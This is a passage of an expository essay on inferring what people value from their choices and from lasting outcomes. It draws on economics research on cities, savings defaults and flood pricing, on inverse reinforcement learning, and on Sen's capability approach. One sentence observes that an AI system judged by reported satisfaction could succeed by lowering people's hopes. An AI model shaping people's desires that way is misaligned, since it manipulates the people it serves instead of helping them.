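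American cities at old portage sites also persisted, but with less sign of harm. A portage is a place where travellers had to carry boats or cargo overland, often to get round rapids. On the James River in Virginia, boats carrying tobacco from inland met ocean-going ships at the falls, and the trading post there grew into Richmond. Canals and railways made the stop unnecessary in the nineteenth century. In *Portage and Path Dependence*, Bleakley and Lin (2012) examined whether people still live near such places.

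Bleakley and Lin studied the "fall line", where rivers in the south-eastern United States drop to the coastal plain. They compared places near where a river crosses the line with other places along the same rivers and along the same line. Places within 15 miles of a crossing are much more densely populated today. The reported gap is 50% to 110%, depending on the measure, but those figures are differences in logarithms. As ratios, places near crossings have about 2.5 times the population density in county data and 3 times in data for smaller areas, and are about 1.7 times as bright at night. Cities also tend to be larger where more land lies upstream, and so more farmers once sent goods through them. Augusta, on the Savannah River, is about ten times the size of Louisville, Georgia, on the much smaller Ogeechee.

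These cities could have survived for the same reason as Detroit, because old buildings and railways made it cheap to stay. In that case they should have shrunk as the old investments wore out, and they should have an unusual number of old or cheap houses. Bleakley and Lin found that portage cities did not decline relative to places that had been equally dense, that a smaller share of their housing dates from the portage era than elsewhere, and that their houses cost about as much as those in similarly dense places. Some large asset that the data don't cover could still be keeping people there. But it seems more likely that people want to live near other people and don't much mind where along the river, and that the rapids only determined the location.

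Persistence is therefore a mistake only if people could have reached a better site and would have gained more from moving together than they lost by moving. Richmond's persistence probably wasn't a mistake, because nearby sites on the same river offer much the same advantages. Persistence may well have been a mistake for some French towns, since sites with better access to water were within a day's walk. Persistence is evidence of a good site when people who are free to settle elsewhere return to it. London, for example, began as a Roman town, emptied, and grew up again in almost the same place.

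### Waiting for the neighbours

Two neighbours, Ana and Ben, are each about to build a front fence. Both like low fences, which let in the light. But burglars choose the easier house, so a low fence next to a high one is a risk. The scores below show how good each outcome is for each of them.

| | Ben builds low | Ben builds high |
|---|---|---|
| Ana builds low | Ana 10, Ben 10 | Ana 2, Ben 8 |
| Ana builds high | Ana 8, Ben 2 | Ana 6, Ben 6 |

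If Ana expects Ben to build low, she should build low too, which scores her 10 instead of 8. If she expects him to build high, she should build high, which scores her 6 instead of 2. Ben is in the same position. Two low fences would be better for both, but once there are two high fences, neither will lower theirs alone. Ana will risk a low fence only if she thinks Ben is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

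A passer-by who knows that low fences are cheaper might infer that Ana and Ben like high ones. She would be mistaken about their options, because Ana could choose only her own fence, not between two low fences and two high ones. If a storm flattened both fences, the neighbours might talk and put up low ones. But if a high fence beside a low one scored 11 instead of 8, each would still build high after the storm, whatever the other did, and they would need a rule or a binding agreement to do better.

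The Boston fire of 1872 was similar to the storm. It destroyed hundreds of buildings downtown and killed 13 people. The city had been growing fast, but many of its buildings dated from when it was smaller and poorer. An owner who put up a good new building paid the whole cost, while the neighbours shared the benefit, and he could not charge much rent on a shabby street. *Creative Destruction* (Hornbeck and Keniston, 2017) uses property records to test whether owners had been waiting for one another to rebuild.

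The American Economic Association's *How the Great Fire of 1872 helped Boston grow* (2017) describes research that valued land separately from the buildings on it. When a single building burned down in the years before 1872, the land under it typically didn't rise in value, since one new building would not change the neighbourhood. After the great fire, everyone knew that the whole district would be new. Within a year, land values in the burned area and the blocks around it rose by about \$13 million, while all the buildings destroyed had been worth about \$12 million. By 1882, buildings in the area were worth 67% more than they would have been without the fire.

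The rise on nearby plots that did not burn is the best evidence of a coordination failure, because nothing on those plots had changed except the prospect of better neighbours. Without that evidence, the explanation might be only that the fire saved owners the trouble of demolition. LSE's *Differences in housing density show that the impact of the 1906 San Francisco Fire is still evident today* reports that blocks that burned had more homes per acre by 1915 than blocks that did not, which this simpler explanation could account for. Under either explanation, the old buildings were poor evidence of what owners would have built on empty land.

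The fire was not necessarily good for Boston. The \$13 million went to landowners, and the comparison leaves out the deaths, the goods inside the buildings and any tenants who could not afford the new rents. The rebuilt district also doesn't show what its owners would have agreed on together. Some owners tried to gather all the bootmakers in one street but mostly failed, and most refused to give up the land the city wanted for wider streets.

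### People whom the rules kept out

The law can keep a place as it is even when its owner would like to change it. Suppose a town's zoning rules forbid plots smaller than an acre. A landowner can sell an acre to one family for \$200,000. Four families from outside the town would each pay \$80,000 for a quarter of it, or \$320,000 in total. The existing residents would together pay up to \$60,000 to avoid the extra traffic. The four families would pay \$120,000 more than the one family, twice what the residents would lose. But only residents vote on the rules, so the one-acre minimum stays and the landowner sells to one family.

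The people who live in this town may like space, as a visitor would infer from the large gardens, but the families who would have preferred a small plot to none live somewhere else. If the extra traffic would cost the residents \$150,000 instead of \$60,000, the rule would do more good than harm by this reckoning, but the street would look the same.

When house prices rise extremely fast without much population growth, some people who wanted to move in may have been kept out. Glaeser and Gyourko found this pattern in a small group of cities, mostly on the Californian coast but also including Seattle and Boulder, and attribute it to legal limits on construction. Sea and mountains can also make land scarce, so high prices alone don't prove that the law is responsible. The neighbourhood "tickets" that Banzhaf and Mangum estimated are more specific evidence, because they vary more with local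 conditions where planning rules are stricter.

Racial segregation is a harsher example. In the first half of the twentieth century, many American property deeds forbade owners to sell to Black buyers, and courts could enforce these terms until the Supreme Court ruled against enforcement in 1948. An observer who assumed that a map of where people lived in a segregated city reflected everyone's choices might conclude that Black and white families both preferred to live apart. The map is much better evidence of what white owners and officials wanted than of what Black families wanted.

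Rents offer some evidence of whether families chose to live in a district, but not enough to settle the question. If Black families could not leave a crowded district, they would bid up its rents above those of similar homes across the boundary. But families might also pay more to stay near relatives and friends, so an observer would need to know what happened to those who tried to leave. The rule can also affect where people live long after it is abolished. A family that was barred from buying in a neighbourhood where prices were rising in 1940 had less wealth to leave to its children, who might then be unable to afford a house there even once the law allowed them to buy one.

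### Correction and long survival

People slowly correct many of these errors by moving to places they like. Glendale and Mesa in Arizona each grew by about 500% between 1970 and 2000. Glaeser and Gyourko found that among warmer American cities, population growth per decade was about 11 percentage points higher where January temperatures were 16 degrees Fahrenheit higher. Most houses in such places are recent, so they are better evidence of what people now want than Detroit's houses are. Even in an old city, an observer can learn more from what people have recently built, altered or pulled down than from the whole housing stock.

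People can also repair a bad outcome without undoing it. France's inland towns did not move to the water, but between 1200 and 1800 the French began building canals that now run for more than 1,880 kilometres. Michaels and Rauch found that towns without coastal access grew faster if they eventually got a canal. The canals are fairly direct evidence that people valued water transport, because people paid to build them.

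A more general defence is that anything that has lasted for centuries is probably useful, since people would otherwise have got rid of it. Edmund Burke defended old institutions on similar grounds. This argument is stronger when people have had more real chances to make a change. Suppose that each generation replaces a harmful arrangement with probability 0.3 and a useful one with probability 0.05. After five generations, a harmful arrangement has survived with probability 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17 and a useful one with probability 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77. Someone who began with even odds should now be 82% confident that a surviving arrangement is useful. But if arrangements are so hard to change that the probabilities of replacement are 0.02 and 0.01, her confidence should rise only from 50% to 51%.

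Surviving a disaster might be a stricter test of whether a city's site is good. Davis and Weinstein's *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* studies the population of Japan's regions from the Stone Age onwards and the Allied bombing of its cities in the Second World War. It concludes that even large temporary shocks do not change a city's size in the long run, and that natural advantages determine which regions are densely populated. If so, the survival of a Japanese city is decent evidence that its site is good.

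The atomic bomb destroyed the centre of Hiroshima, but within five years the centre was the city's main hub again. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* finds that the site's measured features do not explain this recovery. In the paper's model, the centre recovers because people and businesses benefit from being near each other, but the model also has a second stable outcome in which the centre never recovers. People may have gone back because they expected others to, just as Ana builds whatever fence she expects Ben to build. Michaels and Rauch point out that a bombed city usually keeps its property rights, its place in people's minds and a government that wants to rebuild it. Roman Britain lost these, and people abandoned many of its town sites. A quick recovery in the same place is therefore weaker evidence of a good site than a return after everyone has forgotten who owned what.

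### Questions to ask of any outcome

If every household in a suburb drives to the shops, an observer who wants to know whether the residents like it that way should ask who could have changed it. A family can buy bicycles, but it can't bring the shops closer, and a shopkeeper can't open on a corner where the council allows only houses. The observer should also ask how much money and effort the change would have taken, and whether the people able to make it could have acted alone. A council's inaction reveals more about its preferences if it could have permitted a corner shop with one vote than if it would have had to rebuild every road.

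She also needs to know how long people have had to change an outcome. A household may replace its car every ten years, while a street plan can last for centuries, so the cars are better evidence of current tastes than the streets are. Finally, she should ask who bore the effects. The councillors who planned the roads probably drove. Children and people too old to drive have to live with the result, but the layout of the suburb is hardly any evidence of what they would have chosen.

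## Correcting for people's mistakes

A family may be stuck with an old street plan through no fault of its own, but it may also have too little in its pension because it never filled in a form. To infer what people value, an observer therefore needs a mistake model, which describes how people's actions depart from what serves their own goals. The effects of some mistakes cancel out over time, while the effects of others build up.

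Suppose two workers each want to save \$250 a month. The first saves \$200 in some months and \$300 in others, at random. After ten years she will usually be within about \$550 of the \$30,000 she intended to save, an error of less than 2%. The second saves \$200 every month and never gets round to raising it, so he ends up \$6,000 short. An observer who inferred how much each worker wanted to save from their total savings would be nearly right about the first, but would underestimate the amount the second wanted to save by a fifth.

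### Retirement savings after the first year

Many American employers offer a 401(k), a retirement account that employees pay into from their salary, often with a matching contribution from the employer. In 2001 Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found that far more new employees took part when the employer enrolled them automatically and let them opt out than when they had to sign up. Later studies found the same effect, and Choukhmane (2019), in a draft of *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, notes that automatic enrolment can double participation.

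Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, tested the effect by assigning employees in Afghanistan at random to different versions of a savings account. Enrolling people by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as adding 50 cents to every dollar they saved. Blumenstock and his co-authors attribute most of this to the mental effort of thinking through a savings plan and to present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to the present. (Present bias might also explain why some people spend longer on social media than they would like.)

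An observer who looked only at first-year enrolment would learn more about the employer's form than about the employees. The default has much less effect on how much people accumulate. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. For each employee, they calculated how much the account would have grown at a steady 5% return, excluding withdrawals and any employer contributions the employee forfeited. They then converted the result into the constant contribution rate that would have produced the same sum.

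An estimate based on first-year contributions, as in earlier research, suggests that the automatic policies raised saving by 2.6% of income, but the full calculation gives 0.6%. For someone who earns \$50,000, that is \$300 a year instead of \$1,300.

Part of the difference comes from people adjusting how much they save. Employees who had to sign up raised their contributions later and partly caught up, and only 40% of those due for a first automatic increase accepted it. Other reasons have less to do with what people want. Many left their jobs before they were entitled to all of the employer's contributions, and employees who left cashed out 42% of their balances. Employers could close the accounts of those who left with less than \$1,000 without asking them. The sample is small, and the calculation assumes that people who leave will behave the same way in their next job, under the same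 kind of plan.

Choukhmane (2025), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, reaches a similar conclusion with data from more than 100 American plans and a British panel. Automatic enrolment had raised contributions substantially after 12 months, but had raised savings only modestly after 36. Britain introduced automatic enrolment at large employers first, so Choukhmane could follow people who moved to smaller ones that had not yet adopted it. Choukhmane's *Online Appendix for Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* reports that people whose previous employer had enrolled them automatically were 12.8 percentage points less likely to join the new employer's plan than colleagues who came from a firm without automatic enrolment. Some of them may have expected the new employer to enrol them soon.

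A balance after three years is therefore better evidence of what people want than a choice made in the first month. But the comparison can detect only mistakes that depend on the form. If everybody undervalues their old age, both groups will converge on a sum that is too small. Choi and his co-authors cite a model in which present bias explains both why automatic enrolment raises savings and why people spend the money when they change jobs. In that case, the two groups end up with similar balances because the bias persists.

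The errors also last longer for some people than for others. Choukhmane estimates that employees behave as if changing their contribution rate cost them about \$250, which is a larger share of a small salary. In Choukhmane's earlier model, automatic enrolment barely changes most people's wealth at retirement but raises it among those with the lowest lifetime earnings. Poor people's savings may therefore be the least reliable evidence of what they wanted.

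### Prices that contain a mistake

Employees can usually change their contributions at any time, but most people buy few houses and may never see a flood. Suppose a house on a floodplain has a 1% chance each year of \$100,000 in damage. The expected loss is \$1,000 a year, which at an interest rate of 5% should lower the price by \$20,000. Suppose also that half of buyers think the chance is 0.5% and half think it is 1.5%, so on average they are right.

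Their errors still don't cancel out. If the buyers who underestimate the risk outnumber the houses on the floodplain, they will outbid the others, and the houses will sell for only \$10,000 less than safe ones. An economist who knows the true risk and assumes that buyers know it too will conclude that they would pay only 50 cents to avoid a dollar of expected damage.

Something like this seems to happen on real coasts. In *Going Underwater?* (2022), Laura Bakkensen and Lint Barrage describe a door-to-door survey in Rhode Island, where people who worried less about floods were more likely to live near the water. Bakkensen and Barrage estimate that coastal houses cost 6% to 13% more than they would if buyers understood the risk. High prices encourage builders to put up more houses in dangerous places. Since houses last for decades, a later observer may take them as evidence that people don't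 mind floods.

An economist can correct this mistake by asking buyers what they believe. If buyers on the floodplain think the chance of a flood is 0.5%, a discount of \$10,000 means they would pay a full dollar to avoid each dollar of damage they expect. The correction works because a flood has a true probability to compare with the buyers' beliefs, whereas there is no such figure for how much a 30-year-old should care about being 70.

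### Counting only choices that agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, a working paper that they published as an article in 2009, avoid having to say which choices are mistakes. They describe each decision by a set of options *X* and an "ancillary condition" *d*, a feature of the situation that may affect what a person picks but that a planner should not treat as part of what she gets. The default on a form is one example, and the time at which she decides is another. Option *x* is better for her than *y* only if

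she never picks *y* from any set *X* that also contains *x*, under any admissible condition *d*.

For example, an employee can save 0%, 3% or 12% of her salary. She stays at the default if it is 0% or 3%, but switches to 3% if it is 12%. She never picks 12%, so it is worse for her than either of the other rates. But whether she picks 0% or 3% depends on the default, so the rule doesn't rank those two, and an employer can't use it to choose between them as defaults.

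Bernheim and Rangel prove that their ranking has no cycles, and that no rule that always respects choice can rank more pairs of options. The ranking almost matches the conventional one if people's choices are nearly consistent, but it can have large gaps if they are less consistent. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses an experiment in which students who had just received a coffee mug typically wanted \$7.12 to sell it, while those who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at \$3.12. If one person behaved in both ways, the rule would rank the mug above \$3 and below \$8, but could not compare it with \$5.

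Economists can fill some gaps by excluding certain choices, for instance because a salesman confused the buyer. Their conclusions then depend heavily on which choices they exclude. Suppose someone plans on Monday to go running the next day, but watches television instead. Some people would trust the plan, because she made it when she was free of temptation, while others would trust the later choice, because she didn't know until Tuesday how tired she would feel. Bernheim and Rangel accept that choices alone can't settle such a dispute.

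*The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* (Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov, 2015) finds that the best default contribution rate depends on why people stick to defaults and on which of their choices are used to judge their welfare. It finds fairly robust arguments for two very different defaults, the highest rate that the employer will match and zero.

Respecting choice is also difficult when people care about the act of choosing. A shopper may give \$2 to charity at the till because refusing would make her feel guilty. Her choice implies that she prefers giving to refusing, but she might have been happier if the cashier had never asked, and she might feel no pride if a planner took the \$2 on her behalf. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024) argues that standard revealed preference runs into fundamental difficulties in such cases. It proposes describing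 options by the feelings they produce, including guilt, pride and anxiety, and estimating how much people value those feelings. Economists could then compare being asked with not being asked, but they would have to measure feelings, which they adopted revealed preference partly to avoid.

### Reconstructing what people would have wanted

Many behavioural economists set aside some of a person's choices and judge her welfare by what they think she would have preferred if she had reasoned correctly. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, for example, call a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Both critics and supporters call this approach "preference purification".

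Correcting for people's mistakes works well when everyone agrees on what counts as better. Energy companies sometimes sell the same electricity under different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Infante and colleagues accept that it is reasonable to treat this as a mistake, because nobody wants to pay more for the same thing.

Infante and colleagues object that most cases have no such standard. In one experiment, workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. Whatever the delivery time, they were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. The hour of the decision seems a poor reason to want a different snack next week. But the workers already knew what apples and Mars bars were like, so giving them better information would not reveal which they really preferred. Infante and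 colleagues argue that purification assumes an "inner rational agent" with settled preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. Nobody has explained this agent's psychology or why its preferences would be so consistent.

*The econ within or the econ above* presents a reply that distinguishes reasoning well from having attitudes that fit together. On this view, an economist can look for a coherent version of a person's preferences without assuming that an inner agent already holds it. This seems to answer the complaint about psychology, but it doesn't settle the choice of snack, since always preferring the apple is as coherent as always preferring the Mars bar. Coherence also doesn't rule out adaptive preferences, in which a person has come to want only what she can get.

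*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* describes a choice between two principles. Economists can require a person's welfare ranking to be the same in every context, or respect what she chooses in each one. If her choices change with the context, a single ranking will conflict with some of them, and the economist needs a reason to overrule those choices rather than the others.

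### Three explanations of the same behaviour

AI researchers face a similar problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where they infer a person's reward function from their behaviour by assuming that the person acts roughly in line with it. A reward function assigns a number to each state of the world, or to each action in it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of behaviour can identify a person's reward function unless the observer also makes assumptions about that person's mistakes.

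They split every explanation of behaviour into two parts. The reward function *R* describes what the person wants. The "planner" *p* is the rule that turns her wants into actions, and it includes all her biases. If π lists what she would do in every possible situation, an explanation fits her behaviour whenever *p*(*R*) = π.

Consider an employee who always stays with the default contribution rate, whatever it is. Each explanation below fits everything she does.

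| Explanation | Reward for staying | Reward for switching | How she acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is rational | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest reward |
| She always does the worst thing | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest reward |
| She ignores reward | Any number | Any number | Always stays |

Watching her for longer can't help, because the explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation she could be in. The third works with any rewards, so her behaviour puts no limit on what she might want. A machine that tried to help her would keep her at the default under the first explanation and move her away from it under the second. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that whatever such a machine does, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half the maximum possible.

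When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that can write it out. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program that describes the behaviour alone. The three explanations in the table add only a line or two to that program, so they are among the simplest possible.

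An explanation most people would find reasonable needs more information. It might specify that the employee wants to save 6%, finds forms tedious, and underestimates how long she will live, and how strong each bias is. Suppose a description of her behaviour takes a million bits, each absurd explanation adds 100, and the reasonable one adds 10,000. Under a common rule, each extra bit halves an explanation's initial probability, so an observer who followed it would almost completely dismiss the reasonable explanation.

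Even an observer who found the right explanation could not use simplicity to reject its opposite. If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse it again before acting, the predicted behavior stays the same and the program is barely longer. But the new explanation implies that the person most wants what she actually most wants to avoid.

This part of the argument is more secure than the claim that reasonable explanations are more complex than absurd ones. That claim is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing out how much people's judgements of rationality vary. Americans and Indians, for instance, explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. The results also depend on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the reasonable explanation is very short.

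Accumulated outcomes can't separate values from mistakes either, because the same actions produce the same savings and the same cities, whatever values and mistakes led to them. Bernheim and Rangel avoid this problem by defining welfare in terms of choice. But they still assume that choice is a good guide to what a planner should do, which would be false for someone who always chose the worst option.

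Economists disagree about whether impatience is a preference or a mistake. Choukhmane's 2019 model, in which changing contributions costs an employee about \$250, predicted behaviour well in 86 American plans that were not used to estimate it. But the best policy also depends on how patient the policymaker should be, which more data on contributions would not settle. If the policymaker is as impatient as the employees and has no special concern for the poor, the model implies that people should have to sign up, because tax breaks and matching contributions already lead them to save too much. If the policymaker is more patient, the best policy is automatic enrolment at close to the highest rate that the employer matches.

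### Adding assumptions about mistakes

People constantly judge what others want and where others have gone wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behaviour, and call these "normative assumptions". One might be that people don't consistently do what they most want to avoid. Few people would object to this assumption, and it would be enough to reject the second explanation in the table.

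Other evidence can help, but using it also requires assumptions. If the employee says she wishes she had saved more, an observer has good reason to think staying at the default was a mistake. But speaking is also behaviour, so the observer has to assume that she usually means what she says. That assumption is plausible and far weaker than assuming that she always acts in her own interest.

Researchers can also build specific biases into the model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* includes hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward *d* days away counts for only 1/(1 + *kd*) of its value. With *k* = 1, someone would take \$100 today over \$110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's \$110 is worth only \$55 to her now. But she would rather have \$110 in 31 days than \$100 in 30, because those are worth about \$3.44 and \$3.23 to her now. On day 30, she changes her mind and takes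 the \$100.

The paper's simulated character walks towards a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Given data in which she ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, a program that allowed for hyperbolic discounting gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café. A version that treated all her errors as random inferred that she preferred doughnuts.

The second program would become more confident in the wrong conclusion as it saw more evidence, because giving in to temptation isn't random and so doesn't cancel out over many evenings as random errors do. Suppose the program assumes that people pick what they prefer 70% of the time. Someone who prefers the café gives in to temptation on 7 evenings out of 10. Starting from even odds, the program will put the odds that she prefers doughnuts at about 30 to 1. If she gives in on 14 evenings out of 20, it will put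 them at almost 880 to 1.

Volunteers who saw similar walks also tended to explain them by temptation. Their agreement with the program is good evidence that its assumptions about people match ordinary ones, but those assumptions could still be wrong. The 59% figure also depends on the probability assigned to random errors before the program was given any walks.

People may also still be learning what they like. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated learners who might have any of 25 sets of preferences, so a random guess had a 4% chance of being right. A program that assumed the learners had already settled on a way of acting did barely better than chance, even with data from 181 attempts. Programs that allowed for learning often gave the true preferences a probability of 20% or more, even if they modeled the details of that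 learning incorrectly.

Learning can even make preferences easier to infer. Suppose two buttons each deliver an apple or a banana at random. Someone who knows this has no reason to favour either button, so her choices reveal nothing about which fruit she prefers. A beginner who gets an apple and presses the same button again probably likes apples. Similarly, an employee who moves from a default of 3% to 6% after a year reveals more about her wishes than one who stayed at a default of 6%.

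A mistake model doesn't have to be perfect to be useful, but small errors in it can sometimes have large effects. Suppose a driver runs one in every 1,000 red lights. A common formula estimates the difference in value between two options as the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other, which gives 6.9 here. If she didn't see the light in nine out of ten of those cases, she chose to ignore only about one in 10,000 lights, and the estimate rises to 9.2. Reclassifying less than 0.1% of her choices as mistakes therefore raises the estimated value of stopping by a third.

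*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan, 2022) shows that a small error in the mistake model can in principle make the inferred values wrong by any amount. It also identifies reasonable conditions under which the error in the values is at most proportional to the error in the model. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate found in 2024 that even mild errors in the assumed model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward function. An observer can guard against this by repeating the inference with several plausible mistake models. Both accounts of the driver imply that she values stopping at red lights, so the observer can be fairly confident that she does, but not of how much.

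## Checking what people were free to do and be

Someone who always picks the best of her options can still have a bad life if all of them are bad, yet her behaviour may look like that of a contented person. The capability approach judges people's lives by what they are able to do and be. The economist Amartya Sen developed it, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum turned it into a theory of justice.

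In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) explains why counting possessions isn't enough. He compares two poor people. The one with the higher income eats more but is more undernourished, because he has a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. Sen concludes that this richer person has the lower standard of living. Food is a means to being well nourished, and people differ in how much nourishment they get from it. Similarly, someone in a wheelchair needs more resources to get around as well as someone who can walk.

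Sen uses "functionings" for the things a person does or is, such as being well fed or entertaining friends. A person's capability is the set of functionings she could achieve. If she could live as a nurse or as a farmer but not as a doctor, her capability includes the first two lives, even though she will live only one.

### Fasting and starving

Suppose two people are equally undernourished. One is too poor to buy food, while the other could eat but fasts for religious reasons. A doctor who only weighed and measured them would find no difference. But a desire theorist would already judge their lives differently, because the second person has what he wants and the first does not.

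Sen thinks freedom may also matter in itself. If someone chooses one of four ways to live and the other three then become unavailable, she will go on living exactly as before, but Sen argues that it is not absurd to say her standard of living has fallen. He suggests including the available alternatives in the description of a functioning, so that going without food when one could eat is a different functioning from going without food when one can't.

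Checking what people were free to do and be takes more than counting their options. If a woman would rather teach than farm, and rather farm than beg, she is better off choosing between teaching and begging than between farming and begging, though each choice offers two options.

An outcome is weaker evidence that people lacked freedom when more people would choose it. Suppose that in a poor district, 100 people in every 1,000 are undernourished because they cannot afford enough food, and one is undernourished because he fasts. About 99% of the undernourished people (100 of 101) then cannot afford enough food. Voting is different, because many people who could vote would rather not. *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (Nussbaum, 2003) gives the example of the American Amish, who believe it is wrong to take part in politics but support the right to vote. If 300 adults in every 1,000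 stay at home on election day because they don't want to vote, and 50 because somebody has threatened them, only about 14% of the non-voters (50 of 350) were unfree.

### Wanting only what is available

Asking the two undernourished people whether they are satisfied may not solve the problem, because people with adaptive preferences have stopped wanting what they can't have. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster called one form of this "sour grapes", after the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach must be sour. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, on Elster's account, people do this unconsciously to escape the pain of frustrated desire.

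In Sen's harsher examples, a person who is poor, ill and overworked may be satisfied because religion or propaganda has taught him to accept his lot. People who have been defeated all their lives may lack the courage to desire what luckier people confidently desire. They will then report satisfaction, choose the modest option, and offer little money for anything better. Anyone judged by how satisfied people are, including an AI system that can influence what they want, could succeed by lowering their hopes.

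Sen accepts that happiness is valuable and that desires are evidence of what people value, but he objects to treating either as the whole of welfare. He also points out that people often make choices for reasons other than their own benefit. Someone who gives money to famine relief, or does something for the glory of a football team, may be no better off for it.

Experiments can measure how much people adapt. In *The Half-Life of Happiness*, Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2015) studied a charity that gave simple prefabricated houses to very poor families in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay. Many had been living on dirt floors behind walls of cardboard, tin or plastic. The new houses were only 18 square metres and had no bathroom or kitchen, but they kept out the rain. In 74 settlements, a lottery decided which of 2,373 eligible households would be offered a house.

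About 16 months after they received the houses, families who had won the lottery were roughly 40% more likely than the others to be satisfied with their quality of life. The effect was 60% smaller in settlements where the charity had built earlier and families had been in the houses for about 24 months. The gains in satisfaction with floors, walls, roofs and protection from rain were 41% to 55% smaller there. These families apparently got used to improvements in basic necessities, which some researchers had expected people not to do.

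The charity didn't use a lottery to decide which settlements came first, so differences between the settlements could explain part of the gap, although the families had been similar beforehand. In El Salvador, many people without a new house did not answer the question about quality of life, and the researchers counted 84 of them as satisfied. Leaving those 84 people out makes little difference, as the effect is then 63% smaller instead of 60%.

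If the houses hadn't deteriorated, they sheltered the families as well after 24 months as after 16, yet an observer who relied on reported satisfaction would conclude that more than half of the benefit had vanished. A hedonist might agree. But a family that no longer feels pleased about its dry floor might still refuse to go back to a dirt one, so the experiment is stronger evidence against relying on self-reports than against relying on choices.

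People seem to adapt much less to becoming poor. In *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, Clark, d'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2016) followed almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012. Life satisfaction fell when people were in poverty and showed little sign of recovering while they remained poor, so satisfaction appears to be a fair guide to hardship here. But many of these people could presumably remember being better off, so the study is weaker evidence about the people Sen had in mind, who may never have known anything but poverty.

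### Counting a poor person's gain

The bias of willingness to pay towards the rich can be very large. Suppose that a person's satisfaction is the natural logarithm of her income *y*, and that a new park adds *b* to it. The most she would pay for the park, *w*, leaves her exactly as satisfied as she was without it:

ln(*y* − *w*) + *b* = ln(*y*), so *w* = *y*(1 − e^(−*b*)).

She would therefore give up a fixed share of her income. If *b* is about 0.01, the share is 1%. Someone with an income of 100,000 would pay 1,000, and someone with an income of 10,000 would pay 100. They gain equally from the park, but an economist who adds up their willingness to pay will count the first person's gain as ten times the second's. (For the same reason, the wealth accounts described earlier valued a statistical life much less in India than in the United States.)

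Distributional weights correct for this by counting a poor person's dollar for more. The economist multiplies each payment by

(100,000 ÷ income)^η,

where η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as income rises. With logarithmic satisfaction, η is 1.

| Income | Willingness to pay | Weighted, η = 1 | Weighted, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

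The right value of η is hard to establish. If it is 2, the same two payments mean that the poorer person gains ten times as much from the park as the richer one. People's choices can't show which value is right, because each person chooses only for herself, and Sen concludes that we can't compare different people's satisfaction by observing their choices. Economists who set η therefore have to make an ethical judgement or assume that people with the same income get the same satisfaction from it.

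Many economists oppose weights for a different reason. They think taxes are a better way to help the poor. Suppose a city can afford one park. Rich residents would pay 900 for a park in their district, and poor residents would pay 100 for one in theirs. If a poor person's dollar counts for ten times as much, the city should build in the poor district, since 1,000 is more than 900. But it could instead build in the rich district, collect 500 from its residents and give the money to the poor. The rich would be 400 better off than with no park, and the poor would have 500 in cash instead of a park worth 100 to them. Even if half the money were lost in collecting it, the poor would get 250, which is still more than the park is worth to them.

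This is a good argument if the city makes the payment. If it builds the park in the rich district and never collects the 500, the poor get nothing. Weights are most useful when no such payment is likely, but even then the economist has to work out who gains. If a park in the poor district raises rents by as much as the tenants value it, their landlords gain instead, and a weight based on the tenants' incomes will overstate the benefit.

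Weights also don't correct for adaptive preferences. A woman with an income of 10,000 who has stopped hoping for anything like a park may offer 50 for one instead of 100. With η = 1, the economist will count her offer as 500, although she might gain as much from the park as the person whose payment counts as 1,000.

### Measuring outcomes and opportunities

The best-known measure to come out of the capability approach is the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme has published since 1990. It combines life expectancy, years of schooling and income per person. Statisticians convert each of these to a score between 0 and 1 and take the geometric mean. For example, a life expectancy of 72 gives a health score of (72 − 20) ÷ (85 − 20) = 0.8, where 20 and 85 are fixed limits. If the country scores 0.7 for both schooling and income, its index is

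(0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7)^(1/3) ≈ 0.73.

The income score uses a logarithm, so a rise from \$5,000 to \$10,000 per person counts as much as a rise from \$10,000 to \$20,000. But it uses average income, so the index doesn't change if the same total income goes to fewer people.

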